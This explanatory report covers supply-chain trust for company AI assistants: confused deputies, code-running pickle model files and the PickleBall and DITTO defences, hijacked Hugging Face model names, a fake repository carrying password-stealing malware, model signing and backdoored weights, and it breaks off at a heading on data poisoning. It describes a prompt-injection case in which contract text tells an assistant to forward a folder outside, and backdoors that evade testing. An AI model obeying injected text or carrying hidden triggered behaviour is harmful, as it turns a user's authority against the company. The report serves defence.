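# Trust in model weights, tools and plugins inside authenticated AI deployments

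## What an authenticated environment checks, and what it takes on trust

An authenticated environment is a computer system in which users, machines and services must prove their identity before they can connect or act. Company networks usually work this way. Employees sign in through a company account, programs present keys or certificates, and a firewall blocks unauthorized connections. Many companies now run AI assistants inside such environments. A login establishes who has connected but far less about the software already inside, much of which outsiders wrote.

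A company's AI assistant often uses a model from another organisation, libraries from public registries, and tools and add-ons from publishers the company has never dealt with. A component's software supply chain is the people, code, services and build steps through which it reaches the system that runs it. A company trusts a component implicitly when it lets the component act unchecked because of where it sits or who brought it in. An attacker who cannot get past the login has good reason to look for such a component, because it already operates behind the login.

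### One assistant, from start-up to answer

An invented but ordinary company assistant will serve as an example. It has six parts.

- The model is open-weight: its developer published the weights, the numbers that training produced, and someone at the company downloaded them.
- A serving library loads the weights and runs the model on incoming requests.
- A mail tool sends messages. The assistant reaches it over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which an AI application finds and calls outside tools.
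- A plugin, an add-on package, holds instructions and a small script for summarising contracts.
- A delegated token, a string that grants access to whoever presents it, lets the assistant read the document store on an employee's behalf.
- A service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, is the identity under which all of this runs.

Because the model carries out tasks by calling tools, the assistant is an agent in the current sense of the word.

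Suppose an employee asks the company's AI assistant to summarise the newest supplier contract and email the summary to the legal team. The company has added no controls beyond its logins.

| Step | Identity that the system checks | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The machine starts the assistant | The service account's key | What the code does with the account |
| The program loads the serving library and its packages | None | Code from many publishers |
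| The library reads the weights | None | Whether the file is the developer's, and how the model behaves |
| The assistant reads the plugin | None | The plugin's instructions and script |
| The assistant launches the mail tool | None | The tool's code |
| The employee signs in and asks | The employee | Whether later actions match the request |
| The assistant fetches the contract | The delegated token | Who is presenting the token, and what the contract's text contains |
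| The plugin's script formats the summary | None | Whether the summary is faithful |
| The mail tool sends it | The service account's password | Whether the recipient is the one the employee meant |

Only four of the nine steps check anything, and they check people, accounts or tokens, not components.

The mail tool's row depends on how the company installed the tool. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) explains that if a tool is on the same machine, the host program launches it as a subprocess and the two exchange messages through standard input and output. MCP's authorisation rules do not apply to such local tools, which take their credentials from the environment, according to a glossary by the software vendor Zuplo. Here, the environment means the settings the assistant passes to the tool at launch. By default, the tool also runs under the assistant's own account.

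A remote mail tool would involve more checks. Under the new version of the protocol, each remote call since July 2026 has been a self-contained request with no session handshake before it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the calling application to ask for a token that names its intended server, and requires the server to refuse any other token. This protects the tool from callers without the right token, but it doesn't protect callers from a bad tool. It also doesn't stop a thief who has the right token, because requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate to the server. The same document recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage.

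### Four questions that a login does not settle together

To judge a component, a company needs to know its origin, integrity, behaviour and authority. Origin is who made or published it. Integrity is whether it is unchanged since its maker released, or the company approved, a stated version. Behaviour is what it does when it runs, and authority is what it can read, change or call while running. The assistant's parts show why a good answer about one of these cannot stand in for the others, though it is easy to treat it that way.

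The weights may come from a well-known developer and still lack integrity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry group's paper, describes a case in which badly set storage permissions let an insider alter weights without anyone noticing. If an engineer mistypes the serving library's name and installs an impostor's look-alike package, the download may still pass an integrity check because it matches that package's published hash (a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file). Pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version, usually by its hash, would then keep the impostor's package in place.

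A model can come from a verified source and arrive unaltered, yet still behave harmfully. Someone may have poisoned its training data to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and the developer may then publish the model in good faith. A hash computed after the poisoning shows only that the file has not changed since. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks alone cannot rule out such a model.

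A component's authority is separate from its origin and its behaviour. The mail tool may do exactly what its description promises while running under an account that can also open the payroll folder. A bug in the tool could then expose the payroll. The plugin might have access to only one contract at a time, but its script could still drop the liability clause from every summary. Narrow authority limits the harm that bad behaviour can do but doesn't prevent all of it. Doubtful origin is a reason to inspect a plugin more closely, though a plugin by an unknown author may still behave well.

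### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The service account has the widest access of the assistant's six parts, and every component that runs under it has the same access. This is an example of ambient authority, which caused problems long before AI. A program with ambient authority has an account's permissions simply because it runs under that account, whatever task it is doing.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file there, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The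 operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user lacked the authority to write to that file but, without breaking in, got the compiler to use its own authority to do so. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters", because it drew some authority from the user and some from its licence and could not specify which it was using for a given write.

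The obvious patches work poorly. A rule against writing to the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and a rule against writing anywhere in SYSX would block people authorized to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

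Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. The user would give it another for the debugging output, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user never had one. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, show the same fix in Unix. A small launcher opens the debugging file and passes it, already open, to a compiler that needs no wider authority. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that object capabilities are fundamentally different from access control systems.

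In the assistant, the delegated token does part of what Hardy wanted. The document store applies the employee's permissions, so an employee who may not read the salary files cannot reach them by asking the assistant. The mail tool, however, sends under the service account for whoever gets the model to call it. Suppose the supplier's contract contains an instruction to forward the whole folder to an outside address. If the model follows it, which is prompt injection, the supplier has used the employee's authority to read the folder and the company's authority to send mail.

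The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists this general problem, the confused deputy, first among its attacks. The protocol's authorisation rules forbid a server to pass the token it received on to another service, and they require certain proxy servers to get the user's consent for each newly registered client. These rules keep a token for one service from working at another, but they cannot distinguish an email the employee wanted from one prompted by text in the contract, because both reach the mail tool as valid calls from the same assistant.

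### Trust passed down a chain of builds

A company that relies on its serving library also relies on the packages that library calls, the tools that built them and everyone who can publish a new version. This is called transitive trust, and its classic demonstration is Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Thompson worked with the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so each new version has to be compiled by an older one. The first change made the compiler recognise the source code of the Unix login command and translate it wrongly, so that login would accept a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the real one. Anybody reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and put both changes back in. After compiling this version once and installing the result,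 Thompson could delete both changes from the source. From then on, the clean source produced a bugged compiler, which in turn produced a bugged login, "with no trace in source anywhere".

Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not write entirely themselves, and that checking source code, however thoroughly, does not protect them from untrusted code. The same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a chip's microcode, and would be harder to detect at lower levels.

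Taken as a rule, this would forbid the assistant and most other software. Later work has softened it somewhat. In a doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure to the attack described in Thompson's lecture. The tester builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit for bit. A mismatch means something is wrong. The comparison still requires trust, but only the weaker assumption that the two compilers don't contain the same Trojan horse. This method is hard to apply to model weights because a company would have to repeat the training run with the same data and settings, and few could afford that for a large model even if they had the data.

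### Twenty components

The assistant's six parts are a simplification. The Coalition for Secure AI lists many components between a prompt and its answer: input and output filters, a model that turns text into searchable numbers, a database that stores those numbers, retrieval algorithms, a system that assembles the model's context, and identity management services. Each has its own dependencies, so twenty components is a modest estimate.

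Suppose each of the 20 has a 1% chance of compromise over some period, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all of them come through is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

With 100 components, the figure would be 63%. Each component's own chance would have to fall to about one in 2,000 to bring the figure for 20 components down to 1%. The 1% chance assumed for each component is an illustration, not a measurement.

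The 18% figure also assumes that compromises are independent, but in real attacks one compromise can lead to the next, as happened with the LiteLLM library in March 2026. If each component's own chance stays at 1%, the chance of at least one compromise must lie between 1%, when all 20 are compromised together or not at all, and 20%, when no two are ever compromised together. So 18% is already near the top of the range. But assuming independence can greatly underestimate how many components are compromised at once. Under independence, two or more are compromised together less than 2% of the time, and all 20 practically never. If all 20 depend on one build server whose compromise is the only way in, there is a 1% chance of losing everything at once. And if compromising the first component gives an attacker the passwords for the second, 1% was too low a figure for the second from the start.

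### Zero trust and least privilege

Older network defenses guarded the edge, so anyone who got inside, including an intruder, could reach a broad collection of resources. The alternative is called zero trust, and its standard statement is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request while treating the network as already compromised. "Network location alone does not imply trust," so a request from the company's own network must meet the same requirements as one from anywhere else. A successful login does not make the requests that follow it equally valid, and permission to use one resource does not extend to another. NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in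 Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023) applies the principle to services as well as to users and devices, and rules out affiliation and ownership, along with location, as grounds for trust.

Rose and colleagues explain the trust that remains by comparison with an airport, where everyone in the boarding area past the checkpoint counts as screened. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint cannot apply any policy beyond it, so the zone should be as small as possible, with checkpoints close to what they protect.

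This would improve the assistant's security, but only partly. The document store and the mail server would check each request individually, even if it came from a machine in the company's own building. The company would also monitor that machine for missing patches and unapproved software. But the serving library, the weights and the plugin's script all run inside the authenticated environment, and when the assistant makes a request, the mail server cannot identify which of them prompted it.

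Least privilege shrinks the zone by giving each component only the authority its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The mail tool could have its own account and permission to write only to internal addresses. The token could cover one folder and expire within the hour. CaMeL, a research system, builds the same principle into how an agent handles data. These limits don't make the plugin trustworthy or ensure the weights are free of tampering, but they reduce what both can reach. Rose and colleagues call the tenets of their scheme an ideal that a given organisation may not fully implement, and accept that uncertainty about access can be reduced but not eliminated.

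### What the March 2026 guidance adds

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2025) guidance on AI supply chains, first published in October 2025 and updated on 5 March 2026, deals with the components themselves. The US Defense Department backs the guidance through one of its agencies, the National Security Agency, which co-signed it and lists it among its own information sheets. Agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea also signed it.

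On integrity the agencies are blunter than much security advice. Hashes and digital signatures, they note, verify a file only against its source, and reveal nothing about changes that someone made before publication. So they ask for more than a matching hash:

- an AI bill of materials, an inventory which records such things as a model's training data sources and known limitations;
- file formats for weights that cannot carry executable code;
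- a registry of the exact model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, with a fresh test for each new version;
- the minimum permissions for every piece of software.

They also tell organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted, no matter who recommends it. The March revision added sections on quarantining and testing outside data before use and on testing whether models perform as expected, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

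Performance testing is the measure that most directly checks a model's behaviour, but it can miss backdoors. The agencies say a backdoored model performs normally until its trigger appears, so a test without the trigger won't detect the backdoor. They also recommend monitoring inputs and outputs while the model is in use, and warn that the effectiveness of security tools now on sale can be hard to verify.

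All of this is advice, and each organisation decides which measures come first. Tan and colleagues propose enforcing such measures with a gate that checks each component before it enters a trusted environment, then admits, blocks or quarantines it and records why. For the assistant, weights that arrived without a signature and in a format that can run code would stay in quarantine until somebody repackaged them or supplied the missing evidence. The proposal is a position paper and has not yet been evaluated, and Tan and colleagues accept that subtle backdoors could get through.

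Binding rules for the American military come separately from the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026. Section 1512 gave the Defense Department 180 days from December 2025 to write a security policy for its AI systems, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) reports that section 1513 directs the department to draw up a security framework for the AI it acquires and write it into its rules for contractors.

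The joint guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services at some length, but it has the least detail on the assistant's newer parts. For risks specific to language models and agents, the agencies refer readers to other advice, such as the top-ten list from OWASP, a software security foundation. A company that followed the guidance closely would know a good deal about its weights and serving library, but would still have to work out for itself how to judge the mail tool and the plugin.

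## Downloaded model files that run code when loaded

The company's assistant loads its weights at start-up, before any employee signs in. Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers, and Python carries out those instructions while it reads the file. If an attacker wrote them, the attacker's code runs before the model answers its first question.

A downloaded model is usually a folder. Its largest files hold the weights in tables called tensors, each with a name, a shape and a number type. Smaller files hold settings, such as the number of layers, and the vocabulary the model uses to turn text into numbers. Some folders also contain Python code, because a new design may need steps that the standard libraries lack. The weights come in several formats, and almost all the malicious models researchers have found use one called pickle.

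### A file that is also a program

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save an object to disk and rebuild it later, and PyTorch, a leading library for building models, relies on it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PICKLEBALL* (2025). Python follows the instructions in order. Most create something simple, such as a number or a list, but some import a function by name from any Python package on the machine, and others call that function with arguments also stored in the file.

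Pickle runs code on loading because some objects are too complicated to store as plain data, so programmers supply a function that rebuilds them. Pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file, then calls the function when someone loads it. Pickle accepts any function, so an attacker can name the one that runs operating system commands and supply a command of their choice as its argument. People have publicised this danger since 2011, and Python's own documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources.

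### Whose permissions the code has

A program's ambient authority covers all the code it runs, including code from a data file. An attacker's code therefore runs with the privileges of whoever loaded the model, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) note in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. For the assistant, those are the service account's privileges. The code could use the account's key, read the mail tool's password from the assistant's settings, and wait in memory for an employee's delegated token. The login records would look normal because the service account had signed in properly.

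The harm then depends on what the account can reach. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed this on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models. Code in a model they loaded there requested the service account's credentials from the cloud machine and received a token. The token gave access to resources well beyond that model, according to VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison*. An account that could only read the weights and answer requests would have given the researchers much less access.

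### How much pickle is still in use

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted 2.7 million of them in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Each model has its own folder, called a repository. Kellas and colleagues surveyed the site ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Monthly downloads from repositories containing pickle models rose from 500 million at the start of that period to over 2.1 billion by March 2025.

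The figure of 2.1 billion downloads overstates users' exposure to pickle files. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered the weights in a safer format, safetensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle file. The remaining 400 million or so were from repositories that offered only pickle. Twenty-nine of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle.

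Newer models use pickle files less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. Kellas and colleagues had found them in 44.9% of popular repositories of all ages. The two studies identified pickle files somewhat differently, so the comparison is only rough. Old models also stay in use for years. Even in the newer sample, the most popular pickle file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

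### Restricted loading and PickleBall

PyTorch has a restricted loader for pickle files, the default since version 2.6, that allows only a short, fixed list of functions. To measure how often it would refuse existing models, Kellas and colleagues listed the functions used by files in the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the loader would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

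People return to unsafe loading when PyTorch's restricted loader rejects a model. The language library flair, for example, saves models that need functions outside PyTorch's list of allowed functions, so flair's own loading command turns the restriction off. Users who follow flair's instructions lose the protection without choosing to.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the fixed list with one for each library. A harmless model should need only the functions that rebuild its own kind of object, and the library's source code mostly shows which functions those are. PickleBall works out the list before anyone opens the untrusted file:

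1. It starts a queue with the class (the template for a kind of object) that the library uses for its models.
2. It takes a class from the queue. If the class supplies its own rebuilding function, PickleBall permits files to import and call that function, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
3. If the class has no such function, PickleBall permits files to import the class, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
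4. It repeats this until the queue is empty. Each class enters the queue only once, so the process always ends.

The result is two lists, one of the imports a file may make and a much shorter one of the calls it may make. For YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library, PickleBall permits 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. During loading, it replaces Python's normal pickle reader and enforces both lists. If a file contains an import that isn't listed, PickleBall supplies a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Harmless models can therefore load even if they refer to, say, a leftover training setting.

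Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. A harmless model passed only if it loaded and gave the same output on a test input as it did under ordinary pickle. They also ran two scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader on the same files.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
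| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for certain system calls | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits one fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits a separate list for each library | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models (201), while PyTorch's loader loaded 157. PickleBall also blocked every malicious model. It took a median of 14 seconds to prepare a library's allowlist and added less than a millisecond to a typical load.

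PickleBall's success rate varies a lot between libraries. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models, while PyTorch's loader loaded none of them. But it loaded only 15 of 51 YOLOv11 models, largely because those files use inconsistent names for the same functions. The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of its 51 failures. A company that uses neither library might rarely notice PickleBall, but one that works mainly with images would probably turn it off.

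The perfect score against malicious models also needs careful interpretation. Earlier scanning studies had found 82 of the 84 models on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two, so the set contains few unfamiliar techniques from attackers who have not been caught. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 was harmless, which leaves the score at 100% but shows that these files are hard to label. An attacker might also combine permitted functions to cause harm. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule it out. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it.

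### Scanners and false alarms

A scanner inspects a file and reports what it finds, but the user decides whether to load the file. Hugging Face scans every upload and shows the result on the model's page. Researchers have shown that attackers can evade commonly used scanners, but false alarms are a more common problem. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 recent pickle files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Another 2,998 of the recent pickle files, about a third of those with a scan result, were labelled "caution".

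These scanners mostly classify a file by the names of the functions in it, but a name often isn't enough to tell whether the file is malicious. For example, the Python function getattr, which looks up part of an object, appears in attacks and also in ordinary YOLO models. Qin and colleagues built their scanner, DITTO, to examine how a file uses each function. DITTO uses the usual library to find the pickle instructions, then follows them without carrying out the risky ones and records what each would have done. It discards the routine steps, which cuts the record by almost 90% on average, and passes the rest to a language model. The language model then classifies the file as rebuilding a model or doing something else.

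Qin and colleagues tested the scanner DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It missed none of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, also missed none of the malicious files it managed to scan, but it wrongly flagged 28.7% of harmless ones. Another scanner, Fickling, wrongly flagged 99.5%, so its warnings are nearly useless for deciding what to load.

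Malicious files are rare, so this difference in false alarm rates matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious. A company that checked 10,000 files would have 10 malicious ones to find. At the measured rates, DITTO would add about 70 false alarms and PickleScan about 2,870, which is more than most companies would investigate to find 10 files.

All but nine of the malicious files used to test DITTO came from the PickleBall set, so the two studies are not independent tests. DITTO missed nothing with its default language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it missed 24 of the 92 with the small model GPT-4.1-nano. Prompt injection is also a danger, because the language model reads text that an attacker may have written. Qin and colleagues tried one such attack, which DITTO caught, but they describe that test as preliminary.

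Even a correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had publicly flagged. They found 3,757 (22.1%) in use across more than 5,000 projects. In the common ways developers load these models, they found no step that checked where a model came from. Scanners are often wrong, so a flagged model may not be malicious, but these developers had apparently not investigated.

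### Code beside the weights

A model with safe weights can still be dangerous to load if its folder contains harmful Python code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such code only if the developer turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. PyTorch Hub, a smaller model site, has a similar setting. Many developers have to turn on such a setting because the model they want won't work otherwise.

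In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted how many model repositories on five sites include custom code that runs when the model is loaded. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories did, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, and every model on the much smaller OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub included some. Most of the Hugging Face models with custom code generate text, so a company setting up an assistant is more likely than most to have to decide whether to run such code.

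The setting is all or nothing. Once it is on, the code in the folder runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine, and none of the five sites isolates it. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution before it is published. Only Hugging Face has documented automatic scanning, but the model scanners it uses mostly examine weights files rather than the Python code next to them.

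Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 developer discussions and found that many developers thought the setting only allowed the library to read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a version of the model. When the researchers ran general code-checking tools on the custom code, they found plenty of sloppy and risky programming but no clear evidence of malware. Attackers could use this route, but the study gives little reason to think that they were using it widely.

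### What safetensors removes, and what it leaves

Hugging Face created safetensors so that people could share weights in a file that cannot run code. The file begins with a short text header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, which is what attackers misuse in pickle files. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the library before it became the default, as EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes. A badly formed file may still crash a program, but that is much less serious than running an attacker's code.

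It is unclear how many models now use safetensors. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) is the source of a widely quoted figure, 6.6% of models released with weights. That is hard to reconcile with *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025), which gives a figure of over 700,000 models. This would have been more than a third of the 1.8 million models on Hugging Face in mid-2025. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the site's default format but mentions only "tens of thousands" of models. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found it somewhat more common among the most downloaded models than among the rest, but gave no overall share.

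The 6.6% is therefore a poor guide to what a company would download today. The 9.3% pickle share among new, popular repositories is a better one. Around nine in ten of these repositories appear to avoid pickle, though some use other formats, such as GGUF, which is popular for running language models on ordinary computers.

Choosing a safetensors model doesn't always avoid pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file in the repository. Some people who adapt a large model also add a pickle file with their training settings. A company that converts a pickle model itself has to load the original once, and would be wise to do so on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

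A format's safety also depends on the program that reads it. In early 2025, a flaw in Keras, another machine-learning library, let a file in its supposedly safe format run code during loading, even with the library's safe mode on. Digregorio and colleagues address such cases by monitoring what a model does to the machine. Their system permits only the actions they expect while a model is loading, answering or training, such as reading certain files, and reports anything else. It caught all the attacks in their tests and raised no false alarms on nearly 78,000 real models. Because it does not depend on the file format, it can also catch code that waits until the model is answering questions.

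The four common defences cover different routes:

| Source of harm | Scanner | Restricted loader | trust_remote_code left off | Safetensors weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a pickle file | Catches many, with false alarms | Blocks functions not on its list | No effect | Removes the route |
| Python code in the model's folder | Little effect | No effect | Blocks it | No effect |
| Weights that make the model misbehave | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

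For the assistant, safetensors weights with trust_remote_code off would be the simplest choice, because nobody has to judge whether a file is malicious. If a model exists only as a pickle file, a restricted loader is the next best option. Scanning works better as an extra check than as the only one.

### A name is not an identity

All of this assumes that the company has downloaded the model it meant to. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name and the model's name, and developers write both into their code. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported in September 2025 that after an author's account was deleted, anyone could register the author's name again. A stranger could then upload a different model under the same two names, and every program that downloaded the original by name would get the new one.

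A change of owner can make a replaced model harder to notice. When an author transfers a model to another organisation, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the original author later deletes their account and a stranger registers the account name, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's model instead. A company still using the old name sees no interruption or error message.

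Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face, including some whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model with code that would connect back to them, and deployed it. Both attempts gave them access to the environment running the model. On Google's service this was a container with limited reach, while on Microsoft's they gained the permissions of the customer's endpoint. They removed the harmful code afterwards.

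Google had put a green check mark beside models it had verified would run on Vertex AI, and a customer could easily have taken the mark to mean more than that. Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models with missing authors and blocked their deployment. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Palo Alto Networks sells services for this kind of problem, but the demonstrations and Google's response support its account. The company advises developers to pin each model to an exact version and, for sensitive systems, to check the model and keep their own copy.

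An attacker can also use a convincingly similar name instead of taking over an abandoned one. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The copy added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

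The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, says these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fitted two automatic patterns. The download count is therefore weak evidence of how many people ran the script, and HiddenLayer gives no number of victims. Inflated counts can still attract users, because Hugging Face lets people sort models by downloads and likes.

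None of the four defences in the table would have protected someone who followed the instructions, because that person ran the script directly and didn't need to load a model. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password, key and token stored on it.

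## Signed model weights with hidden behaviour

Suppose the company now uses safetensors weights, leaves custom code off and checks the developer's signature before the assistant starts. Loading the file cannot run an attacker's commands, and the signature shows who published the weights and that nobody has altered them since. The company still doesn't know how the model will behave, because someone who influenced its training could have planted hidden behaviour in the weights before the developer signed them.

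### How a model signature works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security tools for open-source software, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tools on 4 April 2025. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) explains that public model hubs don't show users whether an uploaded model matches the one its developer trained.

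The tools sign a model's whole folder as a unit. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format, which works as follows:

1. The developer's signing program computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the vocabulary.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
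4. Before loading the model, the user's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If an attacker changes a single weight, one of the hashes in the manifest no longer matches. If the attacker then updates the manifest to hide the change, signature verification fails.

Developers have to guard private keys for years and replace them after a theft. Google therefore recommends Sigstore, a set of services that replaces the long-lived key with a login. The developer signs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where a developer can spot a signature that somebody else made in their name. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the user's program then checks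 both the certificate and the log entry.

The user has to decide in advance whose signature to accept, because anybody can sign a model under their own name. In the command given in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user enters the expected identity and the service that confirms it. The impostor who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have added a valid signature to the copy, and only a user who required OpenAI's signature would have noticed the problem.

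### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalog, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls NGC the first major model hub to offer model signing. IBM signs its Granite models with the same tools, but describes the feature as experimental and aims it at "security-conscious users".

Both companies leave the checking to the user. To check an NVIDIA model, a user must install the OpenSSF tool, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the check. NVIDIA doesn't say how many users do this. Probably few do, since the study of models flagged by Protect AI found no origin check in the common ways developers load models.

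NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA signed that copy, so the signature shows that the file came from NVIDIA but provides no confirmation from Meta. The certificate used to check the signature also comes from the same catalog service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service might replace the model, signature and certificate together. A company would be safer using a certificate it obtained earlier.

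*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when people run a different file from the one the developer signed. Many users run quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits to save memory. Rounding changes almost every byte, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the quantized copy can sign it, but the user must then trust that they only rounded the weights.

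Maruseac and colleagues want developers to sign models during training and users to verify their signatures at every later handover, including when one model becomes the starting point for another. Doing this consistently would stop most tampering between training and use. Google says this holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

### A gate that asks for more than a signature

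The gate that Tan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 would require signed statements from the developer about the model's training and release. The training statements cover the datasets and their versions, the scripts, the software libraries, the main settings, the hardware and the logs. The release statements cover details such as the file format, any custom code, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs. The developer signs each statement together with the model's hash, so nobody can attach a good record to a different model.

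The gate also scans the files itself and can use reports from security tools that monitored the model as it ran. Even models that pass the gate run with limited access to the network and to files.

Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate, but they intend to try it on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They define coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every model would score 100%, so coverage alone would favour an overly strict gate. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models and time the checks, and those results will be more useful for judging whether the gate is practical for a company.

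Most developers do not yet disclose their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% named their training datasets. A deployment policy that required this information would exclude more than nine in ten of those models before any signature check.

Even a complete and honest record of a model's training data might not help. A developer can truthfully state which web pages a model learned from without knowing that some of them came from an attacker.

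### Poisoning with 250 documents

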